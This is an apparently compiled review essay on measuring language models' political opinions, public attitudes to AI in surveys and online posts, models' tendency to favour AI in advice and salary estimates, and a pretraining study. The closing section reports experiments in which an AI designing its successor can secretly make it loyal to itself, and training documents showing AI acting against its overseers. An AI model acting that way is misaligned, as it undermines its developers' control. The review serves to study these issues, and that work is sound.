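Santurkar and colleagues derived a model's opinion distribution from the probabilities it calculates for the next piece of text, where pollsters would count people's answers. They gave the model a question with lettered options and recorded the probability that each letter would come next. They then left out the option of refusing to answer and scaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%. If a model gives A a probability of 30%, B 20% and C 10%, with the remaining 40% going to other words, the distribution is 50% for A, 33% for B and 17% for C.

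Most of the answers form a scale, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all". The team therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement along the scale that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by two steps counts the same as moving 20% by one step. If a question has N options, the distance can't exceed N − 1, so

score = 1 − Wasserstein distance / (N − 1)

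A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and a score of 0 means all the people chose one end of the scale while the model put all its probability on the other. The team averaged the scores over all the questions.

Here is an invented example with four options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 20% | 40% | 25% | 15% | |
| Model that always picks option 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
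| Model with a different favourite | 10% | 30% | 35% | 25% | 0.87 |
| Model that picks at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.92 |

To match the first model, 20% of the survey answers would have to move to option 2 from option 1 (one step), 25% from option 3 (one step), and 15% from option 4 (two steps). The distance is 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.75, or 0.25 after dividing by 3. To match the second model, 10% of the answers would have to move from option 1 to option 2, 20% from option 2 to option 3, and 10% from option 3 to option 4. The distance is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.40, or 0.13 after dividing by 3.

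A model scores high if its answers are spread out like the public's and its errors are small steps along the scale. It gets no special credit for giving the most common answer. The first model always gives that answer and scores lowest, and no other model that always gives the same answer could score higher here. The random model scores highest because this imaginary public is fairly evenly divided.

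### Which groups the models resembled

None of the nine models matched the public well. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The base models scored highest for moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's later post-trained models scored highest for people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. The table gives the scores for three political groups. The first two rows show the same AI21 model before and after post-training.

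| Model | Stage | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Liberals minus conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Grande | Base | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| J1-Grande v2 | Post-trained | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 | +0.008 |
| davinci | Base | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
| text-davinci-001 | Post-trained | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 | +0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 | Post-trained | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 | +0.019 |
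| text-davinci-003 | Post-trained | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | +0.038 |

The last column is higher for the post-trained models, but only by a few hundredths. Text-davinci-003 also matched liberals less closely than the base model davinci did (0.721 against 0.774), and it matched conservatives even less closely. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 and 003 from a base model other than davinci.

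OpenAI's models resembled groups with similar demographics to the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. Those contractors were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated. But OpenAI has not disclosed who rated answers for the models in the study, so Santurkar and colleagues don't conclude that the raters caused the models to resemble those groups.

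The models' answers poorly matched those of Mormons, widowed people, frequent churchgoers and people aged 65 and over. Almost none of the InstructGPT contractors were over 65. The gaps were again small. Davinci scored 0.770 for people aged 65 and over and 0.795 for those under 30, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.698 and 0.700.

A much larger difference was that text-davinci-003's answers were far more concentrated than real people's. The model typically gave one option a probability above 99%, and it gave a probability of over 99% to approving of Joe Biden. Members of real groups disagree, even when most lean the same way. Like the first model in the invented example, text-davinci-003 scored lower with every group because it left out the minority's answers. When the team replaced each group's distribution with its most common answer, the model closely matched liberals and moderates.

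In a test with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions, telling the models which group's view to give brought their answers only a little closer to that group's. Most scores rose, but the models still matched some groups better than others. The models' lean also varied by subject. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals overall but to conservatives on religion.

### Groups that look similar because they are divided

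In the invented example, picking at random earned the best score. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found the same with real models. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, an official survey covering subjects such as income, work and health insurance. The models tended to choose the option labelled A, regardless of its content. To cancel out such biases, the researchers averaged the results over many different answer orders.

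After this correction, the base models divided their probability almost equally among the options on every question. They did this both for a person's sex, where Americans split about evenly, and for whether the person had given birth in the past year, where most say no. Post-trained models varied more, but even GPT-4 was closer to the American answers than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

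An even split is unsurprising on questions about things a program doesn't have, such as a sex or health insurance. But the researchers repeated the analysis with the Pew questions that Santurkar's team had used, and found that models scored higher for groups whose answers were more evenly divided. The most evenly divided groups in their categories were moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that the base models had seemed to resemble. The least evenly divided were widowed people and those aged 65 and over, whom the models had seemed to match poorly.

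A model that answers nearly at random will score best for whichever group is most divided. This is a simpler explanation for why base models resemble one another than Santurkar and colleagues' suggestion that they learn from similar pools of internet writers. The base models' scores are therefore poor evidence about who wrote their training text.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think the shift towards liberals after post-training could also come from the order of the options. This explanation is less convincing, because Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they changed the order. Tests that don't use lettered options also find that post-trained models lean left.

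### Other countries and languages

OpinionQA covers only the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a similar dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, with 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The paper tests one post-trained model from Anthropic. It scores similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which depends on how much two distributions overlap and ignores the order of the answer options.

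The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They could also be far from any country's. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy, but the model gave that answer a probability of only 1.35%.

Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. When asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than like Russians. Asking it how someone from Russia would answer moved its answers towards Russian opinion, but sometimes too far. For example, about 31% of Russians said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of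 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would answer. Durmus and colleagues warn that such shifts may reflect stereotypes.

They attribute the Western lean to training text and ratings that were mostly in English, with most ratings coming from North Americans. That is plausible, but they didn't test a model with a different mix. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that countries with more evenly divided answers tended to score higher on these questions, so the ranking of countries doesn't depend only on what people there think.

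### Does the lean come from pretraining or post-training?

According to Santurkar and colleagues, post-training moved OpenAI's models towards liberal and educated groups. Ceron and colleagues reached a different conclusion after comparing political text in open training sets with models' stances. The base version of Olmo 3 they tested already leaned in the same direction as the post-trained versions, but more weakly, and it had no statistically significant stance in two of the eight policy areas.

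The results disagree partly because the measures differ. Santurkar and colleagues looked for the group whose whole distribution of answers was most similar to the model's, while Ceron and colleagues measured whether a model supported or opposed a policy. Suppose that 80% of liberals, 50% of moderates and 20% of conservatives agree with a left-wing proposal, and that post-training raises a base model's rate of agreement from 55% to 95%.

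| | Agree minus disagree | Score for liberals | Score for moderates | Score for conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.10 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| After post-training | +0.90 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The first column shows a model that leaned left from the start and leaned further left after post-training. The other columns classify the same answers as moderate at first and liberal after post-training. The two studies also covered different questions, since OpinionQA includes subjects such as relationships and online privacy, while Ceron and colleagues used only policy statements.

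Santurkar and colleagues also tested older base models, from the time of GPT-3, whereas Olmo 3 dates from 2025. Of the models Ceron and colleagues tested, Pythia is probably closest to GPT-3, because its training text also dates from 2020 or earlier. It had the weakest lean, with no significant stance in four of the eight areas and slight support for limits on migration. Newer base models might lean more clearly because their training text includes answers written by earlier chatbots, but the study didn't test this. Pythia's many unusable answers could also hide a lean.

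Who rates the answers could also matter. OpenAI's known contractors were younger and better educated than the public. Anthropic's raters roughly matched the US census, and Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on these raters' judgments had no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. This surprised them, because earlier research had found that such training could change a model's political answers substantially. But because they were comparing countries, a model could have moved from conservative to liberal American opinion and still been closest to the United States.

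For Olmo 3, the evidence suggests that pretraining set the direction of the lean and post-training strengthened it. The example answers used in post-training took significantly stronger stances than the pretraining text in five of the eight areas. However, Olmo 3 is the only model family in the study with data for every stage, and the results are correlations. The GPT-3 base models' answers were too close to random to show whether those models already had a slight lean.

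### Do multiple-choice answers predict what a model writes?

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "strongly agree" and "disagree". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argue that answers to such questions are weak evidence of what a model will write in ordinary use. They tested models on the Political Compass test, which Feng and colleagues had also used.

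When the instructions did not require a choice, all ten models often failed to choose one of the four answers, and three of the four GPT models never chose one. In 95 of the 100 invalid replies the team read, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Earlier researchers had mostly added an instruction such as "you have to pick one option", which removes this neutral behaviour, and then treated the forced choice as the model's opinion.

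Small changes in wording also had large effects. Asking GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" each statement, instead of asking it to "state" its opinion, moved it further across the chart than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Even so, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models in this test, stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

The team then asked the same two models to write a blog post or an opinion piece that took a clear position on each statement. GPT-3.5 reversed its usual answer on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 23. On economic questions, about two-thirds of the changes were from left to right.

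Every reversal was from agreeing to disagreeing, which suggests that some of them had more to do with the format than with politics. Braun (2025) found a similar effect in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. He turned questions with two labelled answers into yes-or-no questions and gave both versions to five models. In English, all five answered "no" more often than they chose the equivalent label. Four did so even when he reversed the meaning of "no" by asking whether they disagreed. His texts were all legal documents, so the effect may differ for political questions, but it shows why researchers should test a statement together with its opposite, as Ceron and colleagues did.

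*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites a 2024 study by Rozado in which models leaned the same way on a range of political tests. That agreement indicates that the lean didn't come from one badly designed questionnaire. Questionnaires in general may still be a poor guide to what models write, since a model could lean left on all of them and still write balanced essays.

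A better reply is to test models on realistic requests. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 kinds of writing request, such as "write a blog about", from 1.77 million real messages to chatbots. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every version with every kind of request gives 212 × 3 × 3,916, or about 2.49 million prompts. The team used a sample of 636,000 prompts to test eight models, and had Llama 3.1 70B judge whether each response was for, against or neutral.

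Each model took the same position, counting neutrality as a position, in at least half of its replies on more than 70% of the neutrally worded issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues. It was mostly neutral on 69 of these, including the ethics of abortion, and took a side on the other 111. Nearly everyone agrees on some of the 111, such as domestic violence. But the model also wrote almost entirely in favour of gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, on which Americans are divided.

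On 20 issues, the team could compare the models with Democratic and Republican voters. It subtracted the share against from the share in favour, giving a scale from −1 to 1. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On ten issues they were more extreme than either party's voters. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models were clearly against it (about −0.5).

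The voters' answers came from opt-in quizzes on the website iSideWith, whose users are probably more interested in politics, and perhaps more partisan, than most voters. The models' distance from ordinary Republicans might therefore be smaller than 0.8. But a bias in the voter data would not explain why the models took sides so consistently. The IssueBench results are good evidence that the lean found by multiple-choice tests also appears in ordinary writing, though not on every issue.

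These results don't show what causes the models' political lean. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues in which models trained to be truthful tended to lean left. A developer could therefore produce a political lean unintentionally, but they don't rule out other explanations. A model with a default stance can usually still argue the other side. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly positive replies on 79% of issues when asked for positive ones, and mostly negative replies on 93% when asked for negative ones, although it often added a point from the opposing side.

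### Default stances in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests still find that models lean left, but how far depends on the model and the method. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that closed models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models that anyone can download. They argue that a single left-right scale is too crude to describe these differences.

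They also had models judge the politics of news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. Such errors could distort the results of most recent studies, which use one model to measure the slant of another.

Other researchers ask people to judge the models' answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings by 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics without knowing which model wrote each one. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as biased towards Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford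 GSB, the business school of one of the researchers.

Democrats and Republicans agreed, so the result is unlikely to come only from Republicans distrusting AI. But people may see an accurate answer as slanted if the facts favour one side, so we can't tell from these ratings whether an answer was biased or just unwelcome. Telling models to be neutral made their answers seem less left-leaning, especially to Republicans, so at least some of the perceived slant depends on how a model presents an issue.

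AI companies now publish their own measurements. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five faults:

- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side
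- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than those of earlier models, the worst of which were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Answers showed little bias on neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more bias than strongly worded conservative ones.

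OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show any political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a thousand were about a contested political question, a tenth of those answers could be biased and the overall rate would still be 0.01%. OpenAI itself chose the definition of bias, wrote the reference answers that guided the grading, and used its own model as the grader.

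Anthropic has reported on political bias in each of its models since February 2025. It gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political viewpoints and checks whether the two answers are equally helpful. The score also depends on whether the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). In November 2025, when the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI", Anthropic published results that put Claude Sonnet 4.5 level with or ahead of its competitors (Fortune, 2025).

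These results depend partly on the grader. Anthropic used Claude to grade the answers, then repeated part of the test with GPT-5. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models' grades differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias.

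Both companies test whether a model treats opposing sides fairly, not whether it matches the public. If 80% of Americans agree with a proposal and a model divides its probability equally between agreeing and disagreeing, the model scores only 0.70 on OpinionQA's measure, although many people would call it even-handed. A model can also pass a test with paired requests and still favor a side by default. GPT-4o-mini usually wrote for whichever side the user chose, but when the user didn't choose, it took a side on about half of the issues in IssueBench.

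## Opinion about AI in online discussion, in surveys and in models

Democrats and Republicans disagree much less about AI than about guns or immigration, so the mix of parties on a platform should have little effect on the opinions about AI that people post there. Users' interest in technology may have a large effect. The companies that train language models have a commercial interest in how people see AI.

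### American surveys in 2026

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results for each year.

| Year | More excited | Both equally | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
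| 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

Concerned people outnumbered excited people by about two to one in 2021 and by almost six to one in 2026. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, and the answers have barely moved since. (In 2021 Pew introduced the question with a short definition of AI, which may have affected the answers a little.)

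Roser compared Pew's result with four other probability surveys from 2026. In all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one, but the positive share depended on the wording. Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, and 9% of people in each survey chose the positive one. Quinnipiac University's March poll asked whether AI would do more good or more harm; 34% said more good and 55% said more harm.

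The share of negative answers is almost the same in the Pew and Quinnipiac surveys, so many people who choose a middle answer may lean towards "more good" when they have to pick a side. This is only a guess, because someone can feel concerned about AI without expecting it to do more harm than good. The surveys also used different methods, as Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone and Pew used its online panel.

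In Ipsos's October survey, 17% of Americans said AI was extremely bad for society and 2% said it was extremely good. The fifth survey, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, also found more negative than positive views among its 1,320 respondents.

Quinnipiac repeated its question in September and got almost the same result (53% more harm, 34% more good). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted AI developers to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

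In Pew's survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, and about one in ten in each party was more excited than concerned. If a platform had 60 Democrats for every 40 Republicans, and its users otherwise resembled the rest of their party, the share who were more concerned would be less than one point higher than on a platform with equal numbers. Party affiliation is therefore unlikely to explain a large difference between posts about AI and the surveys.

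### Surveys outside the United States

Opinion of AI is more favourable in much of the world than in the United States. *Public Opinion*, a chapter of a report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that 59% of respondents worldwide said in 2025 that AI products and services offered more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024. The most comparable American figure is Quinnipiac's 34%, but that question was about good and harm in daily life, so part of the gap may come from the wording. An assistant used worldwide could be too favourable to AI by American standards but about right, or too negative, by those of another country.

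*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) asked 2,002 adults in Britain about enthusiasm and worry separately. 77% were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots, and 70% were worried about the potential risks. These figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of the sample must have felt both. On Pew's question, such people have to choose one feeling over the other or take the middle answer.

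The British sample was also unusually familiar with AI. Enock and Margetts recruited it through the paid research site Prolific and matched it to the population on age, gender and region. But 92.7% of respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of the British public in a 2026 Ipsos study that they cite. If 80% of users and 40% of non-users were enthusiastic about AI (invented figures), 77% of this sample would be enthusiastic, compared with 63% of a sample in which 58% had used a chatbot. An opt-in survey can therefore overstate enthusiasm for AI even when its sample matches the population on age, gender and region.

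### Trust and distrust on Reddit

A large study of Reddit posts about AI found opinion much more evenly split than the American surveys did. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, looked for expressions of trust and distrust in generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They inspected about 90 subreddits and chose 39 about language models, the companies that make them, AI in general or related technologies. They downloaded 1.9 million posts written between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and June 2025, and kept the 197,618 that contained a relevant keyword and enough text.

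Paid annotators labelled a sample of the posts, with five people reading each one. The researchers then tested various models on these labels and chose GPT-4.1 mini to classify the full collection. It classified 29% of posts as expressing trust, 28% as expressing distrust, 7% as expressing both and 36% as expressing neither.

It is uncertain whether trust or distrust is more common. The annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.33, where 1 is perfect). In the sample they labelled, distrust was ahead of trust by 41% to 35%. In the version of the study published in 2026, which covers more than 230,000 posts, trust is ahead by 31% to 26%, according to Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*. But none of these versions comes close to the surveys' ratio of almost six concerned people for every excited one.

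The balance of trust and distrust on Reddit also changed differently over time. Distrust was more common just after ChatGPT's launch, but trust had increased by mid-2023. Between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%. The Facebook vaccine survey partly tracked changes despite its skew, but posts in AI subreddits apparently did not track this one. One possible reason is that many people who posted there became regular ChatGPT users, while most of the public only heard about it.

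### Posts from a wider range of places

Posts about AI on several platforms have been negative more often than positive. In *AI in the Public Eye*, Appiah and Htait (2025) used a language model to judge the tone of 133,004 posts about AI on Twitter, YouTube and Reddit from 2017 to 2024. It classified 46% as negative, 39% as neutral and 15% as positive.

*Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, De Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) combined a survey of 1,013 people in 2018 and 1,000 in 2021 with about 7.5 million tweets from the same period. The survey found widespread concern about job losses (82%), less human services (86%), and privacy and cyberattacks (87% each). The tweets also contained many worries, particularly about ethics and the use of algorithms. But the researchers used the tweets mainly to identify themes, and a theme can be prominent on Twitter without most users sharing the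 worry. Similar worries appear in both sources, but this doesn't show how far opinion on Twitter was from opinion in the survey.

### Communities where AI is unpopular

People also join communities based on their occupation, and some occupations have reasons to dislike AI. In *Translators’ trust and distrust in the times of GenAI*, Rivas Ginel and Moorkens analysed online discussions among professional translators and then surveyed 252 translators. The translators generally had little trust in generative AI for their core work, and many were concerned about data privacy and job security. Because the study included a survey as well as online discussions, this distrust is unlikely to come only from a few vocal forum members. But the survey included only translators, so it can't show how opinion in their forums differs from public opinion.

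Artists' forums are also likely places to find hostility to AI, since image generators compete with the people who post there, but few studies seem to have measured opinion in those forums.

Opinion also differs within the AI subreddits. Pessianzadeh and colleagues had a model infer what kind of person or organisation each post represented. Trust was more common than distrust in posts from business leaders, academics, software developers and people in the technology industry, while distrust was more common in posts from AI ethicists and the general public. The posts often gave the model little information about the writer, and it was considerably less accurate at identifying the type of writer than at identifying trust. Some of the results also changed between versions of the study, with journalists more trusting in the first version and more distrustful in the second.

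The direction of the skew therefore depends on where a developer collects text. A training set with many posts by programmers will probably contain more favourable opinions about AI than one with many posts by translators. Including both groups could make the training set look balanced, although neither group resembles the public.

### Comparing posts with survey answers

The next table leaves out neutral and mixed results, and gives the negative share of what remains.

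| What was counted | Negative | Positive | Negative share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults more concerned or more excited, 2026 | 52% | 9% | 85% |
| US adults expecting more harm or more good, September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 61% |
| Tone of posts on three platforms, 2017–2024 | 46% | 15% | 76% |
| Distrust or trust in AI subreddits, 2022–2025 | 28% | 29% | 49% |

Two good surveys of the same country in the same year differ by 24 points on this measure. Posts from three platforms fall between them, so whether the posts look too positive or too negative depends on which survey they are compared with. Posts in AI subreddits look more favourable than either survey, but for several reasons even this gap does not measure skew.

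People can trust a tool and still worry about what it will do to society. In the British survey, between 63% and 70% of people trusted chatbots at least somewhat for accurate information on subjects such as health, elections and the law, although 70% of the whole sample worried about the risks. Pessianzadeh and colleagues found that most of the distrust on Reddit concerned poor performance. Their classifier found complaints of unreliability in 46,955 posts and of incompetence in 42,068, but a belief that AI had harmful intentions in only 5,662. A programmer who complains that a chatbot broke her code counts as distrustful, even if she is excited about AI. Someone who writes that AI is now good enough to take his job could count as trusting, because he believes it works.

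Tone is also a poor substitute for a survey answer. A post can be angry about a price rise, a news story or another user's comment, and software that looks for negative language may count it as a negative post about AI. Some of the negativity may also come from people going online to complain, as with the tweets about the 2012 candidates.

The choice of subreddits adds a second round of self-selection, because only some Reddit users join a community about AI. Pew found 52 concerned people for every 9 excited ones. If trust meant the same as excitement and distrust the same as concern, excited people would have to be 5.8 times as likely as concerned people to post in these subreddits to produce an even split. That difference is large but not implausible for communities devoted to the technology. Pessianzadeh and colleagues note that Reddit's users are younger and more interested in technology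 than the public.

A fairer comparison would be to ask Pew's question of a random sample of Reddit users, including lurkers, and count how often each user posts about AI and in which subreddits. Wojcik and Hughes did something similar for political opinions on Twitter.

### AI in models' advice and estimates

Models tend to recommend AI when people ask them for advice. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested 11 models from nine companies, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They asked each model 100 questions about what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose and what kind of company to start, and required five ranked recommendations for each question.

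AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place (its average position was 1.2). It was in nearly every list of subjects to study or companies to start, but in only 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists. The overall share ranged from 57% to 86%, depending on the model.

Nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists, so Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias. The questions also asked for the "top" or "most promising" options "right now", and this kind of wording makes models recommend AI more often, according to another study they cite. Someone who asks for a secure career with regular hours may get a different list.

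The team therefore also asked the models to estimate wages, which it could check against records. It took 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs from US Department of Labor files and matched them on year, occupation, state, industry, wage level and full-time status. On average, the models overestimated wages by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the other jobs.

A follow-up used 495 matched pairs in which only the job title changed, while the occupation, place, industry, year and number of positions stayed the same. Using the AI title raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2%, but in the records the AI jobs paid 2.7% more. The models therefore overestimated the pay of AI jobs relative to the matched jobs by about 7% (1.102 / 1.027 = 1.073).

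Those records may understate what AI specialists earn. They give the prevailing wage, which is an official standard rate for an occupation and area, and not necessarily the actual salary. Two jobs with the same occupation, place and wage level tend to have similar prevailing wages, whatever their titles. If employers pay more than the standard rate for AI skills, part of the premium in the models' estimates is correct. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an AI title raises the estimate than that the higher estimate is wrong.

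The last test doesn't have this problem, because it used counts of degrees and other qualifications. The models estimated how many of these a university programme had awarded in a year, given details such as its subject, its region and the previous year's number. They overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by a further 28% compared with similar programmes in other areas of computing. General enthusiasm for technology is therefore a less likely explanation, since the other programmes were also technical. But the models may have overestimated how fast a new subject would grow, and about a third of the programmes had awarded no qualifications that year, which makes relative errors hard to judge.

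All 11 models overestimated AI more than the alternatives in both tests, but favouring AI in advice differs from holding an opinion about it. A person can believe that AI will do more harm than good and still advise a nephew to study it because it will probably lead to a well-paid job. Similarly, a model could put AI at the top of every list and still answer "more concerned than excited" to Pew's question. Salary estimates are even further from opinion, since they are attempts to state a fact.

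### Models' answers about artificial general intelligence

Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025), in *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis in Socially Important Issues*, asked seven models and three groups of people about attitudes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and apply knowledge across many fields as people do. They wrote 39 questions about matters such as excitement, trust, safety and jobs, each with a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). They questioned the models on three consecutive days around New Year 2024 and the people soon afterwards.

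The models averaged 3.77 and the people 2.97. Every model scored higher than every group of people. GPT-4 had the highest score (4.12) and Google's Bard the lowest (3.32).

The people were not a representative sample of any public. Two of the groups, with 134 and 132 members, came from university networks in Serbia, and the third consisted of 71 people from an international community of futurists. Most answered in Serbian, while the models answered in English. The futurists were about as favourable as one of the university groups, scoring 3.09 compared with 3.07.

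Some models also gave different answers from one day to the next. The total score of pplx-70b-chat changed by 16 points over the three days, or about 0.4 on the five-point scale. Bard's score changed by 0.3 on that scale, nearly as much as it differed from the average for people (0.35). GPT-4 differed from that average by more than a full point, which is too much for such daily changes to explain. But all seven models are now old, and later ones may answer differently.

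The lead author has since discussed whether the companies behind the models caused the favourable answers. In *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, he recalls a student saying that commercial models seemed more favourable to AGI than open ones. The published scores don't support this. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard average 3.74, while the open models Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and Mixtral average 3.86. He also says the study did not show deliberate manipulation.

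### Where the favour towards AI could come from

Training text may contain a lot of enthusiasm about AI. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that public discussion increasingly connects AI with growth and innovation, and that models learn this connection. Business news, company announcements and career advice seem more likely than forum posts to present AI as a good investment or a good job. Posts in AI subreddits were about evenly divided, and the wider collection was mostly negative. But the studies of these posts measured trust and tone, and someone can complain about chatbots in a post while assuming that AI companies will make money. To test this explanation, researchers would need to measure how training sets describe AI salaries, investments and courses, as well as whether writers like AI.

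Another possibility is that the training text is out of date. Americans became much more concerned about AI between 2022 and 2023, and earlier writing would contain less of that concern. This could have affected GPT-3.5, one of the models that Bojić and colleagues tested, because its training data ended in September 2021. It is a weaker explanation for the models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested in 2026, unless their developers used very little recent text. Even in 2021, Pew found that twice as many people were concerned as excited. Text that reflected public opinion that year would have been less negative than text from 2026, but still not favourable.

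Post-training could also be responsible. Developers usually tell an assistant that it is an AI, and raters tend to prefer answers that sound helpful, ambitious or agreeable. Trabelsi and colleagues think that both could strengthen a preference for AI. A company could also teach its model to speak well of AI because that helps its business. The pattern appears in models from nine companies in several countries, which suggests a common cause. But the companies have similar post-training methods and commercial interests as well as similar training text, so any of these could be the cause.

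All 18 models in the two studies had gone through post-training, so the results can't separate these explanations. A simple next step would be to repeat the salary test on base models and the assistants built from them. If a base model already gave higher salaries to AI titles, post-training could not be the only cause.

The habit could also reinforce itself if people publish models' recommendations of AI online and later models learn from them. Trabelsi and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

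### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a model on text about AI systems behaving badly makes it more likely to behave badly itself. They pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied the amount of text about AI. Each version took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a chip made for AI.

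The first version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used lists of words to remove documents about AI and about hostile non-human characters, such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They removed about 9% of the main pretraining text this way and replaced it with more of the remaining text to keep the total the same. The third and fourth versions learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents about AI systems in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the total. In the third version's documents, the systems acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and in the fourth version's they acted as they should.

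The team then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the new system loyal to itself. The artificial documents covered situations like those in only some of the scenarios, so that the researchers could test whether the effect would spread to the others.

| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
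|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

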